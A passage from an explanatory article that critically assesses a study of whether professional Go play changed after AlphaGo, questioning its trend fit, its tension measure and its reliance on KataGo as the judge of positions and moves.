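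The straight-line fit supports a rise over the whole period but not a particular starting date, so it doesn't help to choose between these causes. With only 12 results, a change of slope in 2008 is hard to distinguish from chance. The peak in 2016–2019 fits an influence from AlphaGo better, though it could also continue the earlier rise.

The researchers argue that the change in professionals' play isn't simply a result of their getting stronger, because tension falls as skill increases. In games from 2018 and 2019, tension was highest among beginners and lowest among the best amateurs, and in KataGo's games against itself, it fell when the program searched more. This makes general improvement a less likely explanation, but a pattern across amateur ranks may not hold for changes among professionals.

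Random moves produced more tension than professional play did, because they leave many weak groups scattered over the board, so high tension alone isn't a sign of good play. To distinguish good play from random play, the researchers also counted captured stones and measured the distance between successive moves. On these measures, modern professionals were closer than earlier ones to strong programs, mainly because they captured more stones. But modern professionals also played slightly closer to the previous move and touched enemy stones more often, while the programs in the sample of computer tournament games did the opposite. That sample represents expert machine play poorly, because it includes weak programs and many one-sided games.

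### KataGo as the judge

The results on tension also depend on KataGo's ownership estimates. Many professionals now train with similar programs, so their games may contain more positions like those the programs were trained on. If KataGo's estimates change differently in these positions than in others, the measured tension could rise even if the real connections between fights had not changed.

Cerioli and colleagues checked KataGo against Leela Zero in 50 positions and found that they mostly agreed about ownership, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.98. But both programs combine a neural network trained by self-play with tree search, so they may share errors. The positions also came from AlphaGo's games with professionals, not from the full range of years, so the check can't show whether KataGo judges old and new games equally well.

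The problem is more direct when a program judges the quality of moves. A professional who memorises KataGo's favourite replies will score better by KataGo's standard, even where KataGo is wrong. Cerioli and colleagues acknowledge that using KataGo as the reference may favour programs with a similar design, and that some arrangements of stones systematically mislead neural networks. Game results between professionals can't show whether they have improved as a group, because their ratings wouldn't change if they all improved equally. A better test would give new Go problems with proven solutions to players with and without access to the programs, so that neither KataGo nor any similar program had to judge the answers.
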